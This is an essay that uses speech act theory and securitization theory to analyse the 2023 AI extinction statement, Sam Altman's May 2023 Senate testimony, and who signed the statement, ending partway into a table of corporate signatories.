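# AI company leaders who warned in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and how their audiences judged them

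## What does it mean to treat a warning as a political act?

On 30 May 2023, the chief executives of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that AI might cause human extinction and that the world should rank this risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published it as the Statement on AI Risk (here called "the extinction statement"). In the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) observed that the executives were in an odd position, because they wanted tighter regulation of a technology that many of them were "furiously racing to build faster than their competitors".

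Treating the warning as a political act means asking what the executives were doing when they issued it, whom they were trying to influence, and what would have counted as success. Philosophers of language and scholars of international relations have studied such questions for decades, mostly about promises, weddings and wars. Their tools are useful here, though they don't fit perfectly. Whether the executives were right about the danger is a separate question, which people who study AI will have to answer.

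### The companies and their warnings in 2023

Altman led OpenAI, the company that made ChatGPT and GPT-4. ChatGPT, a chatbot released in November 2022, brought the technology to a mass public. GPT-4, a more capable language model, followed in March 2023. A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict, and so produce, more text. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 set up a commercial arm, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money. Microsoft, by far the largest backer, invested $1 billion in 2019 and in January 2023 announced it would invest several billion more.

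Amodei had worked at OpenAI before he, his sister Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021. They released Claude, a rival chatbot, in March 2023. Anthropic's early investors included the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which later collapsed. Google and the venture capital firm Spark Capital then invested, and Amazon promised up to $4 billion in September 2023.

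Unlike the other two men, Hassabis answered to a parent company, because Google DeepMind was a division of Google. He had co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google had bought it in 2014. In April 2023 Google merged it with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put him in charge of both. Google's parent, Alphabet, funded his researchers, who had built AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They released Gemini, their answer to GPT-4, in December 2023.

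The leaders' warnings grew more urgent, by Roose's account, as millions of people took up chatbots and the technology under them kept improving. These were the main ones of the year, with a few by other people that set the scene for them:

- **24 February:** Altman writes in an OpenAI essay that the company will act as if the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks) were existential.
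- **22 March:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes a letter asking for a six-month pause on the largest models; over 1,000 people sign, few of them from the leading laboratories.
- **1 May:** Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, explains that he has left Google so as to speak more freely about the dangers.
- **16 May:** Altman tells a Senate subcommittee that the technology could go badly wrong, and asks for regulation.
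- **22 May:** Altman and two OpenAI colleagues propose an international safety body on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency.
- **30 May:** Altman, Amodei and Hassabis sign the extinction statement.
- **25 July:** Amodei tells a Senate subcommittee that AI could, within two or three years, let many more people carry out large biological attacks.
- **24 October:** Hassabis tells the Guardian that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change.
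- **1–2 November:** Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England sign a declaration that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm.

Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders, who until then had voiced their worries only in private. If Hendrycks was right, these leaders already held their opinions about AI before 30 May, and the news was their decision to state them publicly.

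### Saying something and doing something

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin gave this distinction its standard vocabulary. In *How to Do Things with Words*, Austin (1962) challenged philosophers' old assumption that statements serve to report facts and should be judged only by whether they are true. He began with clear counterexamples. Someone who says "I do" at a wedding is, in Austin's phrase, "indulging in" a marriage rather than reporting on it, and someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet rather than describing anything. Austin called such utterances performatives. The more general term, speech act, covers any utterance by which a speaker does something as well as describing something.

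Austin then separated three things that a speaker does at once. Suppose a woman in a crowded theatre shouts "Fire!" Uttering a word with that meaning is the locutionary act. Warning the people around her is the illocutionary act. The effects of the warning, which may include frightening them or persuading them to leave, make up the perlocutionary act. In Austin's own example, a man says "Shoot her!" (locution), thereby urges or orders another man to shoot (illocution), and may persuade him to do it (perlocution). This distinction has since become close to canonical, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin*.

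A hearer can understand the first act without recognizing the second. If somebody in a field remarks "It is going to charge", Austin noted, a hearer can know exactly what the words mean and still not know whether the speaker meant them as a warning. Austin had a rough test for telling the second act from the third. A speaker can make a warning explicit by saying "I warn you that", but nobody can say "I alarm you that", because whether anyone is alarmed depends on the hearers and on events. A judge who heard the words could decide whether the speaker gave a warning, but would need other evidence to decide what the warning achieved.

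A warning can fail to persuade and still be a warning, but Austin held that a speaker has not warned an audience unless the audience hears the words and takes them in the right sense. He called this requirement "uptake". One of his examples is a man who says he tried to warn somebody "but only succeeded in alarming him".

This is harder to apply to the executives of 2023 than it looks. A senator who thought Altman's warning was sincere but mistaken had given it uptake without believing it. Someone who heard the same words as an advertisement for the product's power may have recognized a warning and judged it dishonest, or, for that hearer, there may have been no warning at all. Austin's account allows either description, and much of the quarrel over the executives' motives involves hearers who could be described either way.

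### What can go wrong with a speech act

Words alone are rarely enough, because the circumstances must also be right. Austin set out the requirements, which later philosophers call felicity conditions, in six rules. There must be an accepted procedure for the act, and the people and the occasion must be right for it. The participants must carry out the procedure correctly and completely. If the procedure is meant for people with certain thoughts, feelings or intentions, the participants must have them. They must also behave afterwards as the procedure requires.

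When a speaker breaks one of the first four rules, the act is not performed, and Austin called this a misfire. In his example, a man walks up to a new ship, smashes the bottle against it and announces that he names it the *Mr. Stalin*. He has not named the ship, because nobody appointed him to do so. A speaker can also lack authority because the hearers never granted it. When one castaway on a desert island tells another to go and pick up wood, the other replies that he does not take orders from him, though the same words from a captain on his ship would have been an order.

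A speaker who breaks either of the last two rules, which cover sincerity and later conduct, still performs the act but abuses the procedure. A man who says "I promise" with no intention of keeping his word has still promised. Austin was firm about this, preferring the saying "our word is our bond", and his reason was partly moral. If a promise were an inward event and the words only its outward sign, every cheat could plead that he had not meant it.

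By the same reasoning, an insincere warning is still a warning. If one of the three executives privately thought the extinction risk absurd, he would have abused the practice of warning, and his hearers could fairly hold that against him, but he would still have warned them. (Whether the speakers believed what they said is a matter of evidence and needs separate treatment.) His insincerity would not show that AI is safe, just as whether there is a fire in the theatre does not depend on what the woman who shouted believed. By the middle of his lectures, Austin had given up any clean division between utterances that are true or false and utterances that succeed or fail, and performatives, too, seemed to him to bear some relation to the facts.

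Austin's six rules suit a wedding better than a warning. The law settles who may conduct a wedding, but anybody may shout "Fire!" Austin himself allowed that one man can warn another by swinging a stick at him, and he admitted that it is hard to say where convention begins and ends in such cases. The rule about later conduct is the hardest to apply to warnings. A promise commits the speaker to doing something, but it is less clear that a warning does. A man who shouts "Fire!" and then settles back into his seat has warned the theatre, yet everyone near him will wonder about him. That unease matters a great deal for companies that announced a danger and went on building, and Austin's rules do not quite explain what is wrong with such conduct.

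### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Austin wrote about single utterances between people who mostly share a set of customs. A group of international relations scholars known as the Copenhagen School carried his idea into politics. One of them, Ole Wæver, argued in his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization* that security is something people do by speaking. A state representative who calls a development a security problem moves it into a special category and claims a special right to use whatever means will stop it. Wæver compared this to betting, promising and naming a ship, a comparison he took directly from speech act theory.

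Three years later, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde set out the full model in *Security* (1998). In an invented example, a defence minister tells parliament that a neighbouring army will overrun the country within days and that he needs the power to censor newspapers at once. The minister is the *securitizing actor*, who presents the issue as a threat. The country is the *referent object*, the thing under threat. The invasion is an *existential threat*, because the country's survival depends on stopping it. Censorship without the usual debate is an *exceptional measure*, an action outside ordinary political procedure, supposedly justified by the need to survive. Parliament is the *audience*, whose acceptance the minister needs.

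The minister's speech is a *securitizing move*, which leads to *securitization* only if parliament accepts it. The distinction matters because such moves are common and easy to make, and most fail.

Wæver reasoned that a threat to a state's existence comes before every other question, because if the state falls, the other questions no longer arise. Whoever persuades an audience that survival is at stake has therefore also persuaded it to put aside its usual weighing of one good against another. Human extinction is the most extreme threat of this kind, because it would end all politics, including budget disputes and elections.

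Scholars disagree about what counts as successful securitization. Floyd's *Extraordinary or ordinary measures* quotes the 1998 book as requiring existential threats, emergency action and "effects on interunit relations by breaking free of rules", which means that the actor stops observing the rules that normally govern dealings with others. Other writers have objected that leaders in liberal democracies often treat something as a security matter without using emergency powers. A licensing law passed by a legislature after hearings would be ordinary politics under the strict standard, but might count as mild securitization under a looser one. Altman asked for licences, among other things, so the choice of standard affects what one concludes about him.

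Treating a warning as a political act doesn't require deciding whether the threat is real. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), a study of American official, scientific and press statements about AI, states explicitly that when an issue becomes securitized, somebody has persuasively portrayed it as a threat to survival, whether or not the threat exists. This can look evasive, but it lets a reader who finds talk of AI extinction silly and a reader who expects extinction within ten years use the same model and agree on what it shows.

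Wæver was uneasy about the practice he described. Those who hold power can always call an issue a security problem to gain control of it, and he thought this self-serving use "cannot easily be avoided". He also doubted that every serious problem benefits from the label, which frames the problem in terms of threat and defence and gives the state a leading role. He was sceptical even of the phrase "global security", because the concept as he understood it had developed around states. Later scholars have been less strict. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that the referent object can now be anything from an individual to humanity as a whole, and that cases in which one global threat includes many smaller ones are called macrosecuritization.

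### What helps a move succeed, and who decides

Stritzel (2007) summarizes the Copenhagen School's theory as resting on the speech act, the actor and the audience, together with three "facilitating conditions" that make the speech act more likely to succeed. Buzan and colleagues took these conditions partly from Austin.

A warning is more likely to succeed if it follows a plot that hearers recognize: a threat to survival, a point after which it will be too late, and a way out if people act now. This condition corresponds roughly to Austin's requirement that the speaker carry out the procedure correctly. The speaker also needs some authority with the audience but need not hold office. A famous scientist or the head of a company may have enough. Finally, it helps if the threat is already familiar. Tanks massing on a border are easy to present as dangerous because people already know what tanks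 do. AI had no such history in 2023. One plausible reason for comparing it with pandemics and nuclear war is that people already feared both.

The conditions make success more likely, but the audience still has to agree. In a 2005 article, *The Three Faces of Securitization*, the political scientist Thierry Balzacq criticized the Copenhagen School on this point. He saw a contradiction in treating the utterance of "security" as an act complete in itself, like saying "I do" at a wedding, while also requiring that an audience be convinced. Convincing an audience depends largely on persuasion, which in Austin's terms is perlocutionary and which no formula can guarantee. Balzacq therefore treated securitization as a strategic practice, closer to campaigning than to christening a ship. He argued that its success depends on the audience's outlook, the circumstances in which it listens, and the power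 that speaker and listener each have. A speech about foreign enemies that persuades nobody in a quiet year may persuade a parliament the week after an attack.

He also distinguished between moral and formal support. An audience gives moral support by sympathizing with the speaker. Formal support is a decision by a body that can authorize action, such as a legislature's vote, and moral support is often not enough without it. A member of the public who tells a pollster that AI frightens her gives the executives moral support but not formal support, because she cannot pass a law.

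Even with that repair, the audience remains the weakest part of the theory. Stritzel complains that it is too vague and has internal tensions, and fifteen years later Wertman and Kaunert (2022) still put the audience first among the elements that need development. This is hardly a problem in the invented case of the minister, because his audience is the parliament in front of him. The executives of 2023, however, were speaking to senators, presidents, newspaper readers, rival companies, investors, possible recruits and their own employees. The theory doesn't settle which of these groups had to accept the warning for it to succeed, and the same sentence may well have won over one group while putting off another.

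### When the speaker makes the threatening thing

Another assumption of the model is that the person who raises the alarm is separate from the threat. A defence minister who warns about a foreign army does not command it. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, however, partly controlled the technology they were warning about, so several parts of the theory apply to them in unusual ways.

One consideration is the leaders' standing. They knew more than almost anyone about what their systems could do because they were building them, and they stood to earn a great deal from them. The expertise and the financial interest came with the same job, so a listener could not accept one without the other. One could argue that the interest made the warning more credible, since a seller who criticizes his own product is more believable than a rival who does. Whether that argument works depends on whether the listener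 thinks the warning hurt sales.

Exceptional measures are also harder to fit to this case. Wæver's state official claims extra powers for himself. A chief executive has no police or army and cannot license anyone, so he has to ask a government to act, and it would then regulate his own company too. That might be a real sacrifice, or it might suit him if the rules fall harder on smaller competitors. He can also stop developing AI, or at least slow down, whereas a defence minister cannot call off an invading army. The executives could reply that if one of them stopped, the others would carry on. That may be correct, but it is a claim about competitors, and an audience has to judge it separately from the claim that AI could cause extinction.

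Sincerity is only one of the six rules in Austin's scheme, but many people who hear the head of an AI company warn of extinction first ask why he is saying so, whereas they would mostly respond to a minister's warning of invasion by asking whether the army is coming. Austin remarked in a footnote that people who act in public let others infer their motives and character from what they did, and gave the example of someone who throws a tomato at a political meeting. The audiences of 2023 drew such inferences freely, and based them on more than the warnings because they could also watch what the companies built, what they lobbied for and whether they ever held anything back.

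## What did Sam Altman tell the Senate in May 2023?

Altman told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that AI could do "significant harm to the world" and that the government should license the most powerful systems. He did not say that AI might cause human extinction, although two senators explicitly raised the end of humanity with him. But he signed the extinction statement two weeks later.

The official record of the hearing is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Altman testified under oath alongside Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a well-known sceptic about current AI systems. The three witnesses testified for just under three hours. Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who chaired the hearing, opened it by playing a computer-made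 imitation of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written.

### The question about his worst fear

Altman's opening statement was mostly cheerful. He hoped that AI would be "a printing press moment", and he believed that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had released so far "vastly outweigh the risks". He also called government regulation critical for dealing with the risks of "increasingly powerful models", but he didn't explain what those risks were.

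In the first round of questions, Senator Blumenthal read out a sentence from a 2015 essay by Altman, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," Blumenthal said, adding that this was his own biggest nightmare. He asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was, and whether Altman shared the concern about jobs.

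Blumenthal's reading of the sentence was strange, since job losses would not cause human extinction. But he had asked Altman two questions, and Altman answered the easier one, about jobs. Altman said he expected AI to have a significant effect on employment that was hard to predict in detail, and that it would eventually lead to better jobs. He said people should think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", and that its users had a great deal of control over it. He added that it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs, though it would entirely automate some jobs. He did not correct Blumenthal's reading or name a nightmare of his own.

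Altman's remark about tools and creatures is consistent with his 2015 essay, because the remark described a product on sale in 2023 and the sentence in the essay was about machines that nobody had yet built. But he had answered a question about those future machines by describing the current product, and a senator new to the subject could easily have concluded that he no longer held the view he expressed in 2015.

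When his turn came, Marcus talked about jobs and then, saying he wasn't sure he was allowed to do this, remarked that "Sam's worst fear I do not think is employment". He pointed out that Altman had never told the senators what his worst fear was, and said he thought they should find out.

When Blumenthal invited Altman to respond, Altman talked about jobs again. He then said his worst fears were that "we", meaning the field, the technology and the industry, "cause significant harm to the world", which he said could happen in many ways. He added that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong", and that OpenAI wanted to work with the government to prevent that.

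Nobody asked what the harm would be. Blumenthal thanked him and hoped other companies would follow his example. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, confirmed that Altman had grown up in St. Louis and then asked about elections.

### How close he came to mentioning extinction

Altman did not say "extinction" or "existential" at the hearing. Neither word appears in his prepared written statement, which OpenAI later posted as Altman (2023), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*. Its strongest language describes future models that could be "significantly destabilizing for public safety and national security". More than three weeks after signing the extinction statement, Altman answered the senators' follow-up questions in writing in Altman (2023), *Questions for the Record*, and again did not mention extinction. The senators had asked mainly about copyright, children,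 liability and testing, but two of them also asked in general terms what Congress should consider or require, and he could have raised extinction in reply.

Altman came closest to addressing extinction in an exchange with Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana. Kennedy told the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that this might not stop them from regulating it badly, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could, intentionally or not, use AI "to kill all of us". He then asked each witness for two or three reforms.

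Altman answered that he wanted a new licensing agency, independent audits, and safety standards "focused on what you said in your third hypothesis". He gave the example of testing whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and get the copies off its developer's computers.

Kennedy had told the witnesses to accept his premise, so Altman's answer doesn't show that he thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. He did treat it as something that safety tests should guard against. Kennedy had described reckless people using AI, but Altman gave the slightly different example of a system that might spread by itself. People who had followed the debate about losing control of AI would have recognized this worry, but Kennedy did not pursue it. He asked instead whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules and whether he made a lot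 of money.

Altman made a similar remark later, when Hawley asked whether he would join the call for a six-month pause. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he preferred safety standards to a pause of fixed length. He expected that OpenAI would at some point find something it didn't understand and have to stop. So far it had seen nothing to make it fear creating "something dangerous even in that process", by which he meant training a model, before any release, but he added that this "may happen". This was a striking admission, because ordinary software does no harm until somebody runs it. Some readers will have missed that Altman made it, because the rush transcript that Tech Policy Press published the same day, Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*, runs his answer on as part of Hawley's speech.

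Near the end of the hearing, Marcus said that the witnesses had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk" and that Altman had alluded to it only briefly. Altman agreed. He thought it was appropriate that the hearing had dealt mostly with current risks, but said that more capable systems were "maybe not super far" away and that Congress should spend time on those too.

Blumenthal and Marcus then both spoke as though they knew what Altman's fears were, although he had still not described them. Blumenthal began, "Having talked to you privately, I agree", and Altman put in, "You know how much I care." Blumenthal said that he did know, and that the increased danger from more capable systems might be closer than many people appreciated. Marcus then said that Altman's sincerity "in talking about those fears" was physically apparent from the next chair.

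The exchange also makes Blumenthal's earlier remark harder to interpret. We can't tell from the transcript whether he really thought a sentence about the survival of humanity was about employment, or whether he knew from their private talks what Altman meant and steered the question towards something that his colleagues and constituents already worried about.

### What he asked for

Altman's proposals were much more specific than his description of the danger. They also changed depending on who was asking and whether he was speaking or writing.

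Altman's written statement didn't ask for a new federal agency, though he is often credited with proposing one. In it he suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", internal and external testing before release, and safety standards that a broad range of experts would help write and update. At the hearing, Marcus was the first to say that the country probably needed a Cabinet-level organization for AI. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina then compared AI to nuclear power, where building a plant requires a licence, and asked Altman whether his tools should require one too. "We've been calling for this," Altman replied. Graham asked whether an agency would be the simplest and most effective way to do it, and Altman said that OpenAI would be "enthusiastic about that". Montgomery, asked the same thing, said she didn't think a new agency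 was needed. When Kennedy asked for reforms a little later, Altman listed the agency first, with the power to take licences away.

In his written answers of 22 June, Altman again left out the idea of a new agency. He supported registration, disclosure and licensing for "future generations" of the most capable models, and noted that governments already license air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. He did not say who would issue the licences. He never withdrew the idea of an agency, so it would be unfair to call this a retreat, but he seems to have gladly accepted the idea when a senator offered it rather than come to Washington to demand it.

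When Mazie Hirono of Hawaii said she could not imagine a licensing scheme vast enough to cover the technology, Altman explained that he meant the licences for systems approaching AGI, not current models. He wanted governments to treat the approach to AGI as seriously as "other very powerful technologies".

Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked him where the line should fall. Altman said the easiest way would be to measure the computing power that went into a model, and to adjust the limit as programmers found more efficient methods. He preferred to define the line by what a model could do, because that would be more accurate, though harder to write into law. Ossoff pressed him for examples. With the caveat that he was only thinking aloud, Altman suggested a model that could help create new biological agents and one that could manipulate a person's behaviour or beliefs.

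The second example fits badly with what he had told Hirono. Earlier in the hearing he had said that one of his greatest concerns was the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade, and to spread disinformation one conversation at a time, with an election due the following year. If persuasion is the threshold and present models can already persuade, some of them might need a licence. He had offered to send Ossoff a more careful answer, so this improvised one shouldn't be given too much weight. Still, his answers that morning left open whether present models would need a licence, which a licensing law would have to settle.

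Altman also told Kennedy that a model should have to pass specific tests before release, and promised to send him more information. Kennedy later asked in writing for the list of dangerous capabilities that OpenAI tested for and the tests a model had to pass. For the capabilities, Altman referred him to the GPT-4 System Card, a long document that OpenAI had published about that model's risks. For the tests, he described a process in which OpenAI sometimes set a numerical target, such as the share of harmful requests that a model must refuse, and at other times relied on "more holistic and qualitative criteria". A safety board reviewed the models that went furthest beyond earlier ones. The reply was candid but didn't list any tests that a model had to pass, so a regulator would have had to write most of the standards that Altman wanted it to enforce.

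For international regulation, Altman pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites in many countries. "I know it sounds naive," he told Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, but he thought it could work because few suppliers made the necessary chips and the United States had power over those companies. When Graham objected that no such body would succeed without China, Altman conceded that it didn't necessarily have to be a world organization, as long as there were standards with "global effect".

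Altman wanted lighter regulation for small companies, individual researchers and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use and alter. Senator Peter Welch of Vermont asked what could go wrong with a new agency. Altman answered that it might slow American companies down and let China get ahead, or impose burdens that OpenAI could bear and a smaller firm could not. "The regulatory pressure should be on us," he said, and on Google and the few others in the lead. He did not want to exempt everyone else completely, because a smaller model could still do great harm.

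Together, Altman's proposals revealed more about his fears than his answer to Marcus did. Dealing with lost jobs or fake polling places doesn't require a test for self-replication or an international inspectorate. A listener could have inferred from the proposals that he feared a danger on the scale of nuclear weapons or epidemics, but that was a lot to expect of senators who had seven minutes each.

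### The post he published six days later

On 22 May, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever published a short essay, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), on the company's website. They defined superintelligence as future AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed the skill of experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of the time. Superintelligence, they wrote, would be more powerful, for good or ill, than any technology humanity had faced before.

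At the hearing, Altman had said only that he wasn't sure how far away such systems were. In the essay, he gave a decade as a possibility. The essay was also plainer about the stakes. An editor summarizing it for business readers in AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power* wrote that superintelligence "might wipe out humanity", a summary that would be hard to draw from Altman's testimony. The essay also returned to his comparison with the IAEA, proposing a similar agency without the qualification he had given Graham.

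The essay also contained an argument that Altman had not made to the senators, even when Hawley asked about a pause. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the three founders considered superintelligence practically inevitable because its benefits were so large, its costs were falling and so many people were working on it. They said that stopping it would take something like a "global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. The essay warned of a graver danger than Altman had described to the senators, but also gave a reason for OpenAI to continue its work.

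Altman is unlikely to have changed his mind about the future of AI in six days, so the difference probably had more to do with the setting. On his own website he could choose the subject and write for people who already knew what superintelligence meant. In the Senate he was under oath before a subcommittee responsible for privacy, answering questions about Garth Brooks songs and local newspapers. A witness who talked about the end of the world there risked losing his audience. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't quite explain why he was still vague after Blumenthal read out one of the most alarming sentences Altman had written and asked him about his biggest nightmare.

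### What the press and the senators heard

Journalists mostly reported that Altman had asked for regulation. The Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023) opened with his statement that government intervention would be critical, followed by his remark that people were anxious about AI and so was he. The full headline of Tech Brew's *OpenAI CEO to Congress* (2023) included the words "Regulate me", and the line below it mentioned lost jobs and election disinformation. Cheddar, a news channel, reported that he proposed an American or global agency, which he had done by the time he answered Kennedy.

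These reports were accurate but incomplete. Altman hadn't warned of extinction, and their writers were right not to say he had. But "Regulate me" slightly oversimplifies his position. He supported some rules for existing products, such as telling people when they are talking to a machine, but he wanted licences for systems that OpenAI had yet to build.

Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman speaks after congressional hearing on AI* paraphrased Altman's "significant harm to the world" as "major harmful disruptions for people". It also mentioned the possible destruction of society, but attributed that fear to critics and other technology leaders. So within two weeks of the extinction statement, a reader could have concluded that Altman held the milder view and other people the extreme one.

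Senators, too, could find their own concerns in what he said. Senator Josh Hawley's office headlined its press release that day with election integrity and company liability. Blumenthal had heard about jobs, Graham about something like a nuclear power plant, and Hirono about the "major harms" that could come with AGI. They could all agree with Altman that the risks were serious without agreeing on what the risks were, which must have helped keep the hearing friendly and bipartisan.

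It also meant that no senator had to decide whether human extinction was a credible danger. Altman got at least part of the uptake that Austin thought a warning needs, since the senators understood that he was warning them. The danger he had in mind was much less clear, and anyone who relied on the hearing alone might reasonably have been surprised on 30 May to find his name under a sentence about extinction.

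## Who signed the extinction statement, who stayed out, and what did signing commit them to?

The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement, as did senior people at Google and Microsoft and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Inflection and Stability AI. The chief executives of Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia did not sign. Signing required no action. It put a person on record as thinking that AI might cause extinction and that the world should treat this as an urgent problem, although at least one signatory later explained that he did not hold that view.

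### What the 22 words contain

The signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on the same level as "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

Signatories therefore accepted that AI poses a risk of extinction and that this risk belongs in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no account of how AI would cause extinction or who would be at fault. It includes no specific measures, deadline, or duties for signatories.

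The statement doesn't specify who should do the "mitigating", so a chief executive might think of governments and a senator of chief executives. Mitigating a risk also means reducing its likelihood or severity, which is a weaker aim than preventing it. A company could keep building more powerful models and argue, without contradicting the statement, that its own safety research was the mitigation.

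The statement also gives no probability of extinction. Someone who thinks the chance is one in two can sign it, and so can someone who thinks it is one in a thousand and considers that far too high. They would probably disagree about whether to keep building the technology, which the statement doesn't address.

These omissions were deliberate. The Center for AI Safety explained in its introduction to the *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks of advanced AI. It wanted to remove this obstacle and create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously. A fact is common knowledge when people know it and also know that the others know it. An engineer who worries about extinction may say nothing in a meeting if she believes she is alone, even when half the room shares her worry. A public list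 of names can change that, since everyone on it can see who else signed.

Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". He said the Center kept the statement short to unite experts who disagreed about the exact risks or the remedies, and that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. His other reason was that people might object to small details in a longer text (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*).

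Speaking for himself in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks went further than the statement and called for guardrails, new institutions, and action by both governments and the AI industry. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed only the one-sentence statement, so their signatures don't show whether they supported these measures.

Some people signed the statement without believing that AI could cause human extinction. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who lectures at Harvard, signed it but wrote later that week, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that he did not think AI posed that risk. He thought it was a risk like pandemics and nuclear war, "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and had read the statement that way. The headlines about extinction surprised him.

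Schneier's reading is odd, given that the first half of the sentence contains the word "extinction", though the second half encourages that reading, since few people expect a pandemic to kill everybody. Schneier ran no AI company, and his mistake, if it was one, is no evidence of what Altman believed. But it means that the number of signatures is only a rough count of the people who feared extinction. Schneier still fitted the Center's stated purpose, because he took some severe risks seriously.

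### Compared with the letter that asked for a pause

Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called the one-sentence extinction statement "yet another warning". The best-known earlier one was the Future of Life Institute's March letter, whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That request was specific enough that if the head of a laboratory had signed it and then trained such a system that summer, anyone who found out could have accused him of ignoring his own advice. It is hard to think of a similar test for the extinction statement.

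The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported that executives from the major AI companies did not support the March letter, which it said went significantly further than the new statement. Altman had complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer, a journalist at Fortune, remarked that the 22-word statement hardly included more nuance but did get rid of "that contentious pause business".

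The joke is slightly unfair to Altman, because a request to stop something has to specify what should stop, while a request to make a problem a priority can leave the details until later. Still, his objection is a little puzzling, because he told Senator Hawley that OpenAI was already doing roughly what the letter asked. His preference for safety standards is a coherent reason for not signing, but signing in March would have given outsiders a date and a threshold to check, which his signature in May did not.

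Meyer went further, writing that the lack of detail was "no doubt a big draw" for people like Altman and Amodei because it avoided any action that could limit their future options. The statement plainly calls for no such action, but Meyer was guessing about the executives' motives, and the Center also had its own reasons for being brief. Hendrycks may have kept the sentence short to attract many people, and the executives may still have found it attractive partly because it was short.

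Signing the March letter was not a binding promise or proof of greater courage. Gary Marcus, the psychologist who testified beside Altman, told the senators that he had signed it "spiritually not literally". He said he didn't know that anyone needed to pause that particular project, but he agreed with the emphasis on safety. Elon Musk was the letter's most famous signatory, and soon afterwards the Los Angeles Times noted reports that he was backing a competitor to ChatGPT called TruthGPT. By the end of May the letter had more than 31,000 signatures, but CIO Dive, a trade publication for technology managers, judged that it "fell flat". Some executives found it vague, and others saw it as a symbolic gesture.

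Several signers of the extinction statement had already signed the letter asking for a pause, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. The extinction statement was weaker than the letter, so they gave up nothing by signing it too. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed only the extinction statement.

In Austin's terms, the signatories asserted that there was a danger and recommended that people give it priority. Someone who asserts something normally stands behind it, so a signatory who later called talk of extinction a fantasy would owe his audience an explanation. But neither act is a promise, so a signatory who spent hardly any of his company's money on a danger he had ranked with nuclear war would look bad without having broken his word.

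A signer could still oppose any particular law without contradicting himself. Altman supported regulation in general, but on a tour of Europe in May 2023, CIO Dive reported, he said that OpenAI would stop operating in the European Union if regulation went too far. He reversed this position two days later. The statement he signed at the end of the month would have been compatible with either position.

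The signers also acted as individuals. The Center listed people with their job titles, and no company signed. When Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, added his name, he expressed his own view without instructing the rest of Microsoft to do anything. A chief executive's signature is harder to separate from his company because he can direct what it does, and many readers probably took Altman's name to mean that OpenAI agreed.

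### The names from AI companies

The list of signatories has changed since 2023. A later copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu as co-founders of xAI, an AI company that Musk did not announce until July 2023. Those entries can't show how the list looked at the end of May.

A copy dated 31 May 2023 is a better guide. Its first fourteen names match those in *Hundreds sign statement "AI is a doomsday extinction-level risk"* (Loosley, 2023), a post to an Australian mailing list on the same day. The page had a "Show More" button at the bottom, so a name missing from the copy may still have been on the list. The table below gives founders and senior executives from the best-known companies, with their titles as listed, and leaves out the many researchers who also signed.

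| Company | On the copy of 31 May 2023 | Only on the later copy |
|---|---|---|
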